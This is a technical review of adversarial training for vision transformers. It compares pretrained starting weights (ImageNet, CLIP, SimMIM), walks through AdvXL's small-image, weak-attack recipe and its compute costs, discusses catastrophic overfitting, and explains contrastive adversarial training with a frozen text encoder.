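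Comparing results across the two papers points to the same conclusion. The plain ViT-B of Singh and colleagues reached 50.0% from ImageNet-1k weights with 150 passes per image in the adversarial stage. The ViT-B of Liu and colleagues reached about the same accuracy, 49.7%, from random weights, but with 1,200 passes and so eight times the adversarial computation. However, the recipes and test images differ, and random weights can do better, as the ViT-B from *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* reached 53.5%.

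Forgetting may be why the final level does not rise. In the Swin-B run with ImageNet-21k weights, clean accuracy fell at first and then partly recovered. Liu and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning as a network trains on something new. A long adversarial stage may overwrite most of what the network had learned only from ImageNet-21k. The fall in clean accuracy does not prove this, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy in nearly every network.

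SimMIM weights gave no visible head start over random weights, and Liu and colleagues conclude that SimMIM's features do not help later adversarial training. Masked-image weights are useful in ordinary training, though. MAE, a similar method, brought the clean accuracy of an ordinary ViT-B to 83.6%, almost as high as ImageNet-21k did. SimMIM may fail to help because a masked-image network has never learned any classes, so it begins with a high clean loss and has to learn the classes while under attack. The networks of Ngnawé and colleagues learned aircraft and car models slowly under the same conditions. If this explanation is right, a few clean epochs on ImageNet-1k before the attacks begin should give SimMIM weights a head start too. *MIMIR* (2023) applies masked-image modelling to adversarial robustness directly.

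### Why the CLIP start did worse

Liu and colleagues attribute the CLIP result to the encoder's training on captions. They argue that the image encoder, once separated from the text encoder, has to be rebuilt to suit adversarial training. They base this on the loss and accuracy curves, which looked as if the network was being rebuilt as it trained.

Rebuilding would explain a slow start better than it explains the final result. A network that lost all its pretraining and learned again from scratch should, given enough time, end up near the random-start network's 49.7%, but this one ended 6.9 points lower. Either it ran out of time, or something about the CLIP weights or the recipe led to a worse solution than random weights did. Too little training could be part of the reason, because the 300-epoch schedule that Liu and colleagues describe applies only to networks without pretrained weights.

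The training recipe could also be the cause. Liu and colleagues chose their augmentation and regularisation through experiments on a Swin-S that started from random weights. Settings that suit random weights can harm pretrained ones, as Singh and colleagues found with weight decay. A learning rate too high for CLIP's weights could wipe out their features in the first few epochs, which would also look like rebuilding in the training curves.

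The CLIP encoder also came without a classification layer. With a new random layer on top, the network's clean loss on ImageNet starts about as high as a random network's, whereas the ImageNet-21k networks of Singh and colleagues could already classify the 1,000 classes before adversarial training began. The SimMIM result is consistent with this explanation, since SimMIM weights also lack a classifier for ImageNet's classes.

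ARES-Bench does not show which of these accounts is correct. It has no ViT-B that started from ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k weights, so its table does not even show whether the problem is specific to CLIP or would affect any pretrained ViT-B under this recipe. Singh and colleagues got 50.0% from a pretrained ViT-B, which makes a general problem less likely, but they used a different recipe.

### CLIP weights on CIFAR-10 and Caltech256

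CLIP weights also did poorly on smaller datasets. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned ViT-B networks against seven-step PGD at 8/255. The CLIP encoder was pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned web images. The table gives results for fine-tuning all the weights, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-10.

| Starting weights | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | Caltech256, clean / robust |
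|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ImageNet-1k | 87.9% / 50.5% | 52.8% / 25.9% |
| Ordinary, CLIP | 78.5% / 45.3% | 37.2% / 5.3% |
| Adversarially trained, ImageNet-1k | 89.3% / 51.6% | 71.0% / 36.7% |

CLIP trails by about five points on CIFAR-10 and twenty on Caltech256. The Caltech256 run barely learned the task, and some other runs failed altogether. When Hua and colleagues froze the CLIP encoder and trained only small added matrices (LoRA), the model scored 4.86% on both clean and attacked images. A network that gives every image the same answer would also score the same on both.

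They also trained only the final layer against attacks. On CIFAR-10, this gave 0.2% robust accuracy with ordinary ImageNet-1k weights, 0.0% with CLIP weights pretrained on two billion image-caption pairs, and 35.8% with adversarially trained weights. The final layer could not use the ordinary ImageNet or CLIP features robustly, so any benefit from those weights has to come from changing the features themselves.

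The study does not rule out the learning rate as a cause. Hua and colleagues searched over four learning rates and four weight decays, but they list the chosen settings by method and dataset, so it is unclear whether they ran a separate search for CLIP. Another of their experiments suggests that the new final layer and the learning rate interact. With an adversarially trained Swin-B on Caltech256, fitting the new layer before training the whole network raised robust accuracy from 49.1% to 55.4% with attacked images and to 52.9% with clean ones. The best learning rate for the whole network was also five times lower when the layer had been fitted on attacked images. A random final layer apparently damages good features early in training, and this may also happen in CLIP networks.

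### Forty backbones on six small datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers far more starting points, with 40 pretrained networks fine-tuned on six datasets of 1,020 to 6,922 training images each, including aircraft, cars, flowers and satellite photographs. The study tuned learning rates and weight decays for each combination of network, loss and dataset, using separate values for the pretrained part and the new final layer. The comparison therefore doesn't rely on one recipe suiting every network, although each search was limited to 140 minutes.

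The study used two losses. One was the standard adversarial loss. The other, TRADES, adds a penalty for changing the prediction under attack to the ordinary clean loss:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, f(x) is the network's set of class probabilities, KL measures how much two such sets differ, and β was 1. Training attacks took ten steps at 4/255. The published score adds up five accuracies on each of six datasets: one on clean images, one on images with common corruptions such as blur, and three under AutoAttack, each with a different kind of perturbation limit. The table divides that sum by 30 to give a mean accuracy, so its figures can't be compared with robust accuracy on ImageNet.

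| Network | Pretraining | Standard adversarial loss | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-1k | 48.0% | 54.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k | 53.3% | 66.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 50.4% | 56.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CLIP on LAION-2B | 51.4% | 64.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CLIP, then ImageNet classes | 32.5% | 48.8% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 37.7% | 41.7% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 29.1% | 30.7% |
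| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| ViT-B | CLIP on LAION-2B | 28.5% | 42.8% |
| ViT-B | CLIP, then ImageNet classes | 19.4% | 50.8% |

With TRADES, starting from weights pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised the ConvNeXt-B's mean by 11 points and lowered the ViT-B's by 11. Test sampling error is below one point for these means, so it cannot explain the gaps. But any single comparison is doubtful, because each mean rests on one search and one training run per dataset, and the runs are unstable. Changing only the loss moves the mean of the ViT-B trained with CLIP and then on ImageNet by 31 points.

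The CLIP results are evidence against the idea that an image encoder does badly because it is used without its text encoder. The ConvNeXt-B encoder was also used without its text encoder, yet it beat ImageNet-1k weights under both losses, and with TRADES it had the second-highest total of all 80 combinations of network and loss. For the ViT-B, CLIP weights were nine points behind ImageNet-1k weights with the standard loss and level with them under TRADES. Liu and colleagues and Hua and colleagues both used a ViT-B with the standard loss, the combination in which CLIP also does badly here. TRADES includes the clean loss, so a network can learn the classes from clean images even while every attack succeeds. That would help most when a high clean loss is holding back training, but the study did not test this explanation.

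Masked-image weights gave mixed results. A ViT-B with MAE weights from ImageNet-1k was slightly behind the supervised ViT-B under both losses (35.5% and 36.4%). EVA-02-B, a newer transformer with masked-image pretraining on ImageNet-21k, reached 58.7% with TRADES and ranked sixth. The benchmark has no EVA-02-B with other weights, so this result may be due to the model's design rather than its pretraining. A ViT-B with weights from DINO, another label-free method, reached only 22.1% with the standard loss and 17.8% with TRADES.

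The ConvNeXt-B gains mostly reflect how quickly the network adapts, and not necessarily a higher final level, because training was very short. With a batch size of 1,042, 50 epochs amount to about 50 weight updates on the flowers and 330 on the cars, compared with about 750,000 for the random-start networks of Liu and colleagues. Longer training might still not close the gap, because the few thousand photographs used for adversarial training cannot replace what the network learned from millions.

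Cutting the training to five epochs changed the order. With TRADES, ConvNeXt-B then averaged 21.4% from ImageNet-1k weights, 19.3% from ImageNet-21k and 15.4% from CLIP, so weights from the larger datasets were ahead only with longer training. Adversarially trained weights helped most in short training. They took the first four places in the five-epoch ranking, but the best of them ranked ninth after 50 epochs.

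### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest test of Liu and colleagues' account would be a longer run. If the CLIP encoder only needs rebuilding, its robust accuracy on ImageNet should keep rising towards that of a randomly initialised encoder. A sweep over learning rates, with a lower rate for the encoder than for the new layer, would show whether the training recipe is the cause. To measure forgetting, one could pause the run every few epochs, freeze the features and fit an ordinary linear classifier to them on clean images. If the classifier's accuracy collapses in the first epochs but not at a lower learning rate, that would link forgetting to the recipe.

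Two more runs are needed to separate the effect of losing CLIP's text encoder from that of lacking an ImageNet classifier. In one, the CLIP image encoder would be trained on clean ImageNet-1k images before adversarial training, so it would have a classifier but no text encoder. In the other, the final layer would start from CLIP's text vectors for the 1,000 class names, which would initially preserve the connection to text. If clean training alone removed the 6.9-point drop, losing the text encoder could not be the cause. In the small-dataset benchmark, CLIP networks with ImageNet training did worse than plain CLIP in three of four cases, but this is only weak evidence because they still had to learn new classes. Other researchers keep using the text encoder during adversarial fine-tuning, so their networks never have to learn a new classification layer.

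To learn whether pretrained weights only speed up adversarial training or also raise final accuracy, researchers still need to train the same network from random, ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k weights, with complete schedules of 50, 100, 300 and 600 epochs and settings tuned for each start. Testing on all 50,000 validation images would be precise enough to detect a lasting advantage of one percentage point.

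## Cheap adversarial pretraining with small images and weak attacks

Ordinary pretrained weights can shorten adversarial training, but the network still has to learn nearly all of its robustness in the adversarial stage. AdvXL, the framework of Wang and colleagues, trains adversarially from the start and saves computation by using small images and weak attacks in a long first stage. The largest network they trained this way, a ViT-g with about a billion weights, reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

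### The two stages as an algorithm

For a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k with a radius of 4/255, training goes like this:

1. Begin with random weights.
2. Shrink each training image to 112 × 112 pixels, so that it gives 49 tokens instead of 196.
3. Attack the small image with a single step of 4/255 (PGD-1) and update the weights on the result. Continue for 256 million samples, or 200 passes through the dataset.
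4. Switch to images of 224 × 224 pixels. Attack each one with three steps of 4/255 (PGD-3) and update the weights. Continue for 20 or 30 more passes.

The two largest models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, follow the same plan with different numbers. The first stage uses 5.12 billion samples from DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. These images have no class labels, so this stage compares each attacked image with captions instead. It uses two attack steps and images of only 84 × 84 pixels (36 tokens with 14-pixel patches). The second stage uses 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels (256 tokens), and the third uses 6.4 million at 336 pixels (576 tokens), both with three attack steps.

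The attack steps are coarse because each one is as large as the whole radius. If δ starts at zero, the first step moves every colour value up or down by 4. The projection cancels any further step in the same direction, and a step in the opposite direction restores the original value. PGD-3 can therefore only change each value by −4, 0 or +4. The paper's main text does not specify whether δ starts at zero or a random point.

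Some architectures cannot take such small inputs. Wang and colleagues could not train an unmodified Swin transformer at 112 pixels, because its last stage would have a 3 × 3 grid of features, smaller than the 7 × 7 windows in which Swin computes attention.

### Earlier ways to use fewer tokens

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers*, give a count of the arithmetic in a ViT. Leaving out very small terms, one layer with p tokens, each a vector of d numbers, takes

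$$C_{\text{layer}} \approx 12\,p\,d^2 + 2\,p^2 d$$

multiplications, each paired with an addition. The second term comes from comparing every token with every other. ViT-B has 12 layers and d = 768, which gives 17.4 billion multiply-adds for 196 tokens, and the second term makes up only 4% of that. The total is thus almost proportional to the number of tokens, and with 49 tokens it falls to 4.2 billion.

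Researchers had already used smaller images in adversarial training. Wong and colleagues trained their ImageNet ResNet-50 in three phases, first on images resized to 160 pixels, then on images resized to 352, and finally on whole images. An epoch took 20 minutes in the first phase and 96 in the last. But Wu and colleagues considered this kind of training unusable for ViTs, so they removed tokens instead.

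In Wu and colleagues' experiments with one-step attacks on ImageNet, removing a random 40% of the patches cut the training time of a ViT-B from 86 hours to 55, but accuracy under a 100-step attack at 2/255 fell from 50.1% to 36.8%. Their method instead removes the tenth of the tokens that have the least influence on the others, according to the attention weights, after each layer, so the last layer processes about 31% of them. Training this way took 56 hours and gave 51.1% accuracy under the same attack. They always tested with all patches present.

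AdvXL took its approach from ordinary CLIP training. The FLIP method had borrowed masking from masked-image modelling and trained CLIP with 50% to 75% of the image patches removed. In *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training*, Li, Wang and Xie (2023) looked for better ways to shorten the input. They trained an L/16 encoder for 6.4 passes through LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned web images, and then for about a third of a pass on full-sized images. With about a quarter of the usual tokens, the encoder reached 67.6% accuracy on ImageNet with random masking, 68.5% with block masking (which removes large connected areas) and 68.9% with resizing. They argue that filling in missing patches is useful training only if many are missing, whereas matching images to captions works best if the input keeps as much information as possible.

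They also found that performance drops less in larger encoders when the input has fewer tokens. Resizing images to cut the input from 197 tokens to 17 lowered the score by 6.2 points for an S/16, 4.3 for a B/16 and 3.0 for an L/16. This work's method is called CLIPA. AdvXL, which has three of the same authors, uses both CLIPA's resizing and its short stage of training on full-sized images.

### What small images cost in accuracy

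Wang and colleagues tested the same reductions in adversarial training with a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k. Each row of the table describes only the first stage. Every run then continued for 20 epochs at 224 pixels with PGD-3.

| First stage | Tokens | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels | 196 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Resized to 160 pixels | 100 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
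| Resized to 112 pixels | 49 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Resized to 96 pixels | 36 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
| Block masking, 50% | 98 | 72.3% | 52.0% |
| Block masking, 75% | 49 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Random masking, 50% | 98 | 72.0% | 51.9% |
| Random masking, 75% | 49 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Resizing to 112 pixels lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points. With 49 tokens, the three methods rank as they do in CLIP training, but resizing beats random masking by 6.0 points of robust accuracy here, compared with 1.3 points for the CLIP encoder. The models and datasets differ, so the attack may not be the reason for the wider gap. Still, masking has a drawback specific to adversarial training. A removed patch cannot affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and the attack does not change it. With 75% masking, the network never trains against an attack on the whole image.

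Resizing keeps the whole picture under attack, and it does not make the threat any smaller. Each pixel of the small image is a weighted average of pixels in the large one, with no negative weights. If D stands for the resizing, then

$$D(x+\delta) = D(x) + D(\delta), \qquad \|D(\delta)\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

An attacker who can change each pixel of the 224-pixel image by up to 4/255 can therefore change each pixel of the resized 112-pixel image by at most 4/255. If a network resists all such changes to the small image, the same network with a fixed resizing step in front of it resists all such changes to the original. Training on small images thus teaches robustness at the intended radius, but the network misses fine detail.

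Reducing the image size from 112 to 96 pixels saves a quarter of the tokens but lowers robust accuracy steeply, by another 2.6 points. Yet the largest models train with 36 tokens, the same number as the ViT-B at 96 pixels. Li and colleagues found that larger encoders tolerate fewer tokens, which is the reason to expect this to work, but they showed it only for training without attacks. AdvXL has no first stage with full-sized images for ViT-H or ViT-g, so it is unclear how much accuracy those models lost.

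### Why the second stage recovers so much

The number of attack steps in the first stage makes almost no difference to the final robust accuracy. With one, two and three steps, the ViT-B reached 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%. Clean accuracy was highest with one step, at 73.0%, compared with 72.1% with two and 71.8% with three. The step size also differed, at 4/255 for the one-step attack and 3/255 for the other two.

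These figures all come from after the second stage. Without it, the network is much weaker:

| Second stage after PGD-1 training at 112 pixels | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| 224 pixels, PGD-1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 224 pixels, PGD-2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 224 pixels, PGD-3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |

The stronger attack accounts for only 1.9 points of the 13.2-point gain in robust accuracy, although the recipe is usually summarised as weak attacks first and strong attacks later. The other 11.3 points appear when the second stage still uses a one-step attack. Going from one step to three also lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points.

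Most of the gain must therefore come from the change of image size or from the extra training. With 16-pixel patches, a 112-pixel image has 49 patches and a 224-pixel image has 196. A network moved to the larger size must adjust to objects that span four times as many patches, each with finer detail. This probably takes much less training than learning robust features from scratch. The results of Wu and colleagues fit this account. Their random token dropping, with no later stage on all tokens, lowered the ViT-B's score by 13 points at 2/255 and 3.4 at 4/255. In AdvXL, which includes such a stage, masking half the patches lowered the score by 2.6 points.

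Extra training alone does not seem to be enough. When Wang and colleagues used the second stage's computation for a longer first stage instead, the results were much worse, though they give no figures. A second stage also brings a new learning-rate schedule, which may raise accuracy by itself. Results for the 224-pixel, PGD-1 network before its second stage would help to separate these effects, but they are missing. If that network's robust accuracy were also near 40%, image size could not be the main cause. The network trained at 160 pixels improved from 43.2% before the second stage to 53.9% after it. This gain was almost as large as the 112-pixel network's, although the 160-pixel images were much closer to full size, which suggests that the mismatch in size is not the whole explanation.

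### Catastrophic overfitting

Because the first stage uses one-step attacks, it risks catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of resistance to multi-step attacks. In a CIFAR-10 run from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this as overfitting to the weak attack rather than to the training images.

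A one-step attack works well as long as the loss is nearly linear around the image. If g is the gradient at x, then

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta$$

and the best allowed perturbation is δ = ε·sign(g), which is exactly what FGSM computes. If the loss surface curves sharply within the radius, the gradient at x gives little information about where the loss is high. Training can then make the one-step loss small in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can bend so that the one-step attack lands somewhere harmless.

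Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending with the cosine between the loss gradients at x and at a random nearby point, which equals 1 for a linear loss. The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the epoch of the collapse. They also reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

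The linear account also explains why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it makes the attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that it also makes the average perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. At radius 8/255, the recommended random start gives perturbations about as long as a plain step of 7/255. Networks trained with that plain step reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% with the random start (both with early stopping). A random start only raises the radius at which training collapses. Training still collapsed at 10/255, and even two-step PGD failed at larger radii.

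Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied why training does not recover. Pan saved the weights of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 every 100 updates, together with a running average of the weights. Between two saved points, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. Because the loss barely changes in that direction, its gradient does little to move the weights back. Pan proposes resetting the weights to their average when robustness on validation images drops.

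Weak attacks are also poor at detecting the problem. After the collapse in Pan's run, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%, although a ten-step attack broke the network.

### Why the first stage of AdvXL did not collapse

The AdvXL ViT-B evidently had not collapsed by the end of its first stage, because it still had 39.3% accuracy under PGD-20 after training at 112 pixels and 43.2% after training at 160 pixels. Its accuracy was 50.6% at the end of the second stage, which used PGD-1. Wang and colleagues do not examine why the model did not collapse, so the explanation has to come from other experiments.

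The radius is probably the main reason. Most collapses in the literature occurred on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, twice the ImageNet radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse when they ran one-step training on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255, and the gradients lost their alignment only gradually. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM did not, the opposite of what happens on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds. The runs followed the 15-epoch schedule of Wong and colleagues, and a network could still collapse later in a 200-epoch stage.

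Evidence conflicts on whether transformers are naturally safer. *SORA* reports that a ViT-S trained on small datasets kept an alignment measure close to 1, while the same measure could fall to about 0.7 in ResNets. On ImageNet, though, Wu and colleagues repeated one-step ViT training three times at their default radius of 2/255, half that of AdvXL, and found it very unstable, with accuracy occasionally dropping to zero. They also found that larger models within a family were sometimes less robust than smaller ones, which they attribute to the same kind of overfitting. Using a transformer and a small radius is therefore not enough to prevent these failures.

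In their experiments, removing patches stabilised training, as did attention dropout, which randomly disables parts of the attention computation. They suspect that both act as regularisation. AdvXL's first stage also has few tokens, and its ImageNet recipe adds heavy augmentation, weight decay and stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. Any of these might have prevented a collapse, but AdvXL does not test removing them one at a time.

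The three-step attacks in the second stage might also correct a network that had begun to overfit to the one-step attack, so the good final result of the full-sized run does not prove that the first stage was free of such overfitting. Wang and colleagues do not explain why they trained ViT-H and ViT-g with two attack steps in the first stage, and the ablation with ViT-B does not justify the choice. If one-step training is riskier for large transformers, as the results of Wu and colleagues suggest, the extra step would be a sensible precaution. Anyone repeating the recipe could check for overfitting by running PGD-20 on a few hundred images at regular intervals during the first stage.

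### Counting the computation

Wang and colleagues give the training compute of each run in units of 10¹⁰ GFLOPs. A simple rule reproduces their figures. For each stage, multiply the number of samples N by the K + 1 passes and by the computation F of one forward pass, then add up the stages:

$$C = \sum_{\text{stages}} N\,(K+1)\,F$$

For the ViT-B, F is 4.2 GFLOPs at 112 pixels and 17.4 at 224, counting one multiply-add as one operation. The first stage takes 256 million × 2 × 4.2 ≈ 2.15 billion GFLOPs. The second, with 38.4 million samples, takes 38.4 million × 4 × 17.4 ≈ 2.67 billion. The total is about 4.8 billion GFLOPs, and the paper gives 5 billion. The rule leaves out the backward passes, so the actual operation count is several times higher, but this has little effect on comparisons between runs.

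The short stage uses 13% of the samples but 55% of the computation for this network, so small images save less than the ablation suggests. Wang and colleagues list the 112-pixel run at a quarter of the full-sized run's compute, which is right for the first stage alone. Including a second stage of 20 epochs raises the ratio to 37%. They also put the second stage at around 60% of the first stage's computation, but the rule gives 83% for 20 epochs and 124% for 30.

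The length of the second stage is uncertain. The ablation lists 25.6 million samples (20 epochs), while the scaling table lists 38.4 million (30 epochs) for what looks like the same ViT-B, with the same 73.0% clean and 52.5% robust accuracy. The compute figure fits 30 epochs, since 20 would give 0.4. In the first version of the paper, from January 2024, Wang and colleagues reported 73.4% and 53.0% for the run with 38.4 million samples and 73.0% and 52.5% for the ablation, so there were probably two separate runs. The ImageNet-1k results for ViT-L and ViT-H also changed slightly between versions. The instructions in Wang and colleagues' public code repository cover only evaluation and the two largest models, so they don't resolve the discrepancy. Ten extra epochs seem to add about half a point, too little to change any conclusion from the ablations. But if the scaling table contains 20-epoch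 runs for ImageNet-1k and 30-epoch runs for the larger datasets, it slightly overstates the benefit of more data.

The same rule works for the ViT-g, where F is roughly the number of weights (1.013 billion) times the number of tokens, plus the attention term, which is noticeable only at 336 pixels. The token counts include one extra token that the network uses to collect information about the whole image.

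| ViT-g stage | Samples | Tokens | F, in GFLOPs | Passes | Compute, in 10¹⁰ GFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 pixels, PGD-2 | 5.12 billion | 37 | 38 | 3 | 57.8 |
| 224 pixels, PGD-3 | 38.4 million | 257 | 268 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 336 pixels, PGD-3 | 6.4 million | 577 | 622 | 4 | 1.6 |

The total is 63.5, and the paper gives 63.4. At this scale the later stages take only 9% of the computation.

Wang and colleagues state that training on all 5.12 billion samples at full resolution with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much computation as their actual run. Elsewhere in their paper, "full resolution" means 224 pixels, and at that size with PGD-3 the rule gives 549 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, or 8.7 times as much. The factor reaches 20 only if every image is at 336 pixels. Even at 8.7 times, the run would have needed about 100 times the computation of the best earlier model on their list, a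 Swin-L, which is more than most groups could manage. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the small images. In the first stage, they reduce the computation about sevenfold, while using two attack steps instead of three reduces it by only a quarter.

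## Learning from captions: adversarial training without class labels

An attack on an ordinary classifier raises the cross-entropy loss, which requires a correct class for every image. Web images have captions instead, and a caption like "our first winter in the new house" does not correspond to any class on a fixed list. On web data, AdvXL therefore uses the loss from CLIP training, which measures how well a batch of images matches a batch of captions. The attack changes the images to raise this loss, and training then updates the weights to lower it.

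### The contrastive loss and one training step

Take a batch of n images x₁, …, xₙ with captions t₁, …, tₙ. The image encoder f, with weights θ, turns each perturbed image into a vector, and the text encoder g does the same for each caption. Dividing each vector by its own length gives

$$u_i = \frac{f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)}{\|f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{g(t_i)}{\|g(t_i)\|}$$

All these vectors have length 1, so the product uᵢ·vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between image i and caption j. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss that Wang and colleagues use is

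$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image i from the n captions in the batch. The second is the probability of choosing the right image for caption i from the n images. The temperature τ is a positive number, adjusted during training, that sets how much a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities.

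One training step goes like this:

1. The text encoder turns the captions into v₁, …, vₙ.
2. The attack changes the images within the radius to raise L, using the same signed gradient steps as in training with labels.
3. The image encoder's weights move in the direction that lowers L on the perturbed images. The text encoder's weights stay as they are.

The caption vectors do not depend on the perturbations, so a single pass through the text encoder is enough for all the attack steps and the weight update.

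With this loss, unlike with class labels, the attack on one image depends on the other images in the batch, because each image is also a possible wrong answer for the other images' captions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of loss to make an existing CLIP model robust, and formulates the attack as a joint search over all n perturbations.

### A batch of three pairs

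Suppose a batch has photographs of a fox, a dog and a bicycle, and τ is 0.1. The similarities below are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, the attack changes only the fox photograph.

| Photograph | "a fox in the snow" | "a dog on a beach" | "a blue bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox, clean | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Fox, attacked | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Dog | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Bicycle | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

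For the clean fox, the three exponentials are e³ ≈ 20.1, e² ≈ 7.4 and e^0.5 ≈ 1.6, which sum to 29.1. The right caption gets 20.1/29.1, or 69%, and the negative logarithm of that is 0.37. After the attack, the right caption gets 33% and the dog caption 60%, so this term rises to 1.11.

The attack also changes the terms for the captions. The probability of matching the fox caption to the fox photograph falls from 73% to 54%. For the dog caption and the dog photograph, it falls from 71% to 56%, even though the dog photograph is unchanged, because the altered fox photograph now matches the dog caption more closely. The average loss over all six terms rises from 0.28 to 0.49.

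The gradient shows why the fox moves towards the dog caption and not the bicycle caption. Write p_ij for the probability that image i gives to caption j, and q_ij for the probability that caption j gives to image i. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{2n\tau}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n}(p_{ij}+q_{ij})\,v_j \;-\; 2v_i\right)$$

For the clean fox image, the total weights on the fox, dog and bicycle caption vectors are −0.58, +0.47 and +0.13. The attack therefore pushes the image's vector away from its own caption and towards the wrong ones, nearly four times as hard towards the dog as towards the bicycle. Because the attack can change only the pixels, the vector's actual movement also depends on how the encoder responds to small pixel changes.

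The weight update then applies the same formula to the attacked image, with the sign reversed. The weight on the fox caption is now 1.12, so the update pulls the image towards its caption about twice as strongly as it would have pulled the clean photograph.

### Why the text encoder can stay frozen

The caption vectors serve the same purpose as the classification layer in an ordinary network, which holds one weight vector per class and multiplies each by the image's features. In the contrastive loss, the n captions in each batch form a temporary layer with n "classes". *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes CLIP's text encoder as a classifier in AdvXL's first stage.

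The threat model lets the attacker change pixels but not words, so the text encoder does not need to learn to resist attacks on its input. If its weights were also updated, training could lower the loss by moving the caption embeddings towards those of the attacked images, which might damage the language representations the encoder learned in pretraining.

Xing and colleagues tested this in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* by fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/32. When they trained only the image encoder, average robust accuracy over 14 datasets was 39.2% under a PGD attack with a radius of 1/255. When they also trained the text encoder, robust accuracy fell to 35.7% and clean accuracy fell from 55.8% to 53.8%. The effect may not be the same size in AdvXL, because its image encoder starts from random weights, whereas both encoders here started from trained CLIP weights.

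Wang and colleagues trained a ViT-L/16 on LAION-400M with frozen text encoders of three sizes, changing nothing else. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 62.2% with the Base and Large encoders and 62.3% with the Huge one. Clean accuracy was 80.5% or 80.6% in each run. These differences are well within sampling error.

Web captions are mostly short, so even the Base encoder may capture nearly everything useful in them. The ViT-L also trained with ImageNet labels before the test, which could have erased small differences. All three encoders were trained with CLIPA, so the result does not show that a badly trained text encoder would work as well.

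### The clean training behind the text encoder

The frozen text encoder was pretrained in CLIPA alongside an image encoder on clean web images, so its vectors reflect what things look like as well as what words mean. In their comparison with earlier models, Wang and colleagues mark the networks that started from pretrained weights and leave ViT-H and ViT-g unmarked. This is accurate for the image encoders, but the full training setup also includes the pretrained text encoder.

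The compute figures also leave out the earlier run. For the ViT-L/16 on LAION-400M, one forward pass takes about 15.3 GFLOPs at 112 pixels and 61.4 at 224. The first stage uses 2.56 billion samples with two passes per sample, and the second uses 38.4 million with four. The total is (7.83 + 0.94) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, so the image encoder's adversarial training accounts for all of the published figure.

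The missing compute can be roughly estimated. The L/16 run of Li and colleagues made 6.4 passes through LAION-400M, which is also 2.56 billion samples. If the text encoder came from a run of that length on 112-pixel images, the image side alone took about 3.9 units, or 44% of the published total. In *Double Visual Defense*, a follow-up to AdvXL, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) state that they trained their text encoder on clean data with the same schedule as the adversarial run, which suggests a similar proportion. People who already have a trained text encoder do not need to repeat this training, but a comparison of total training compute should include it.

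### LAION-400M and DataComp-1B

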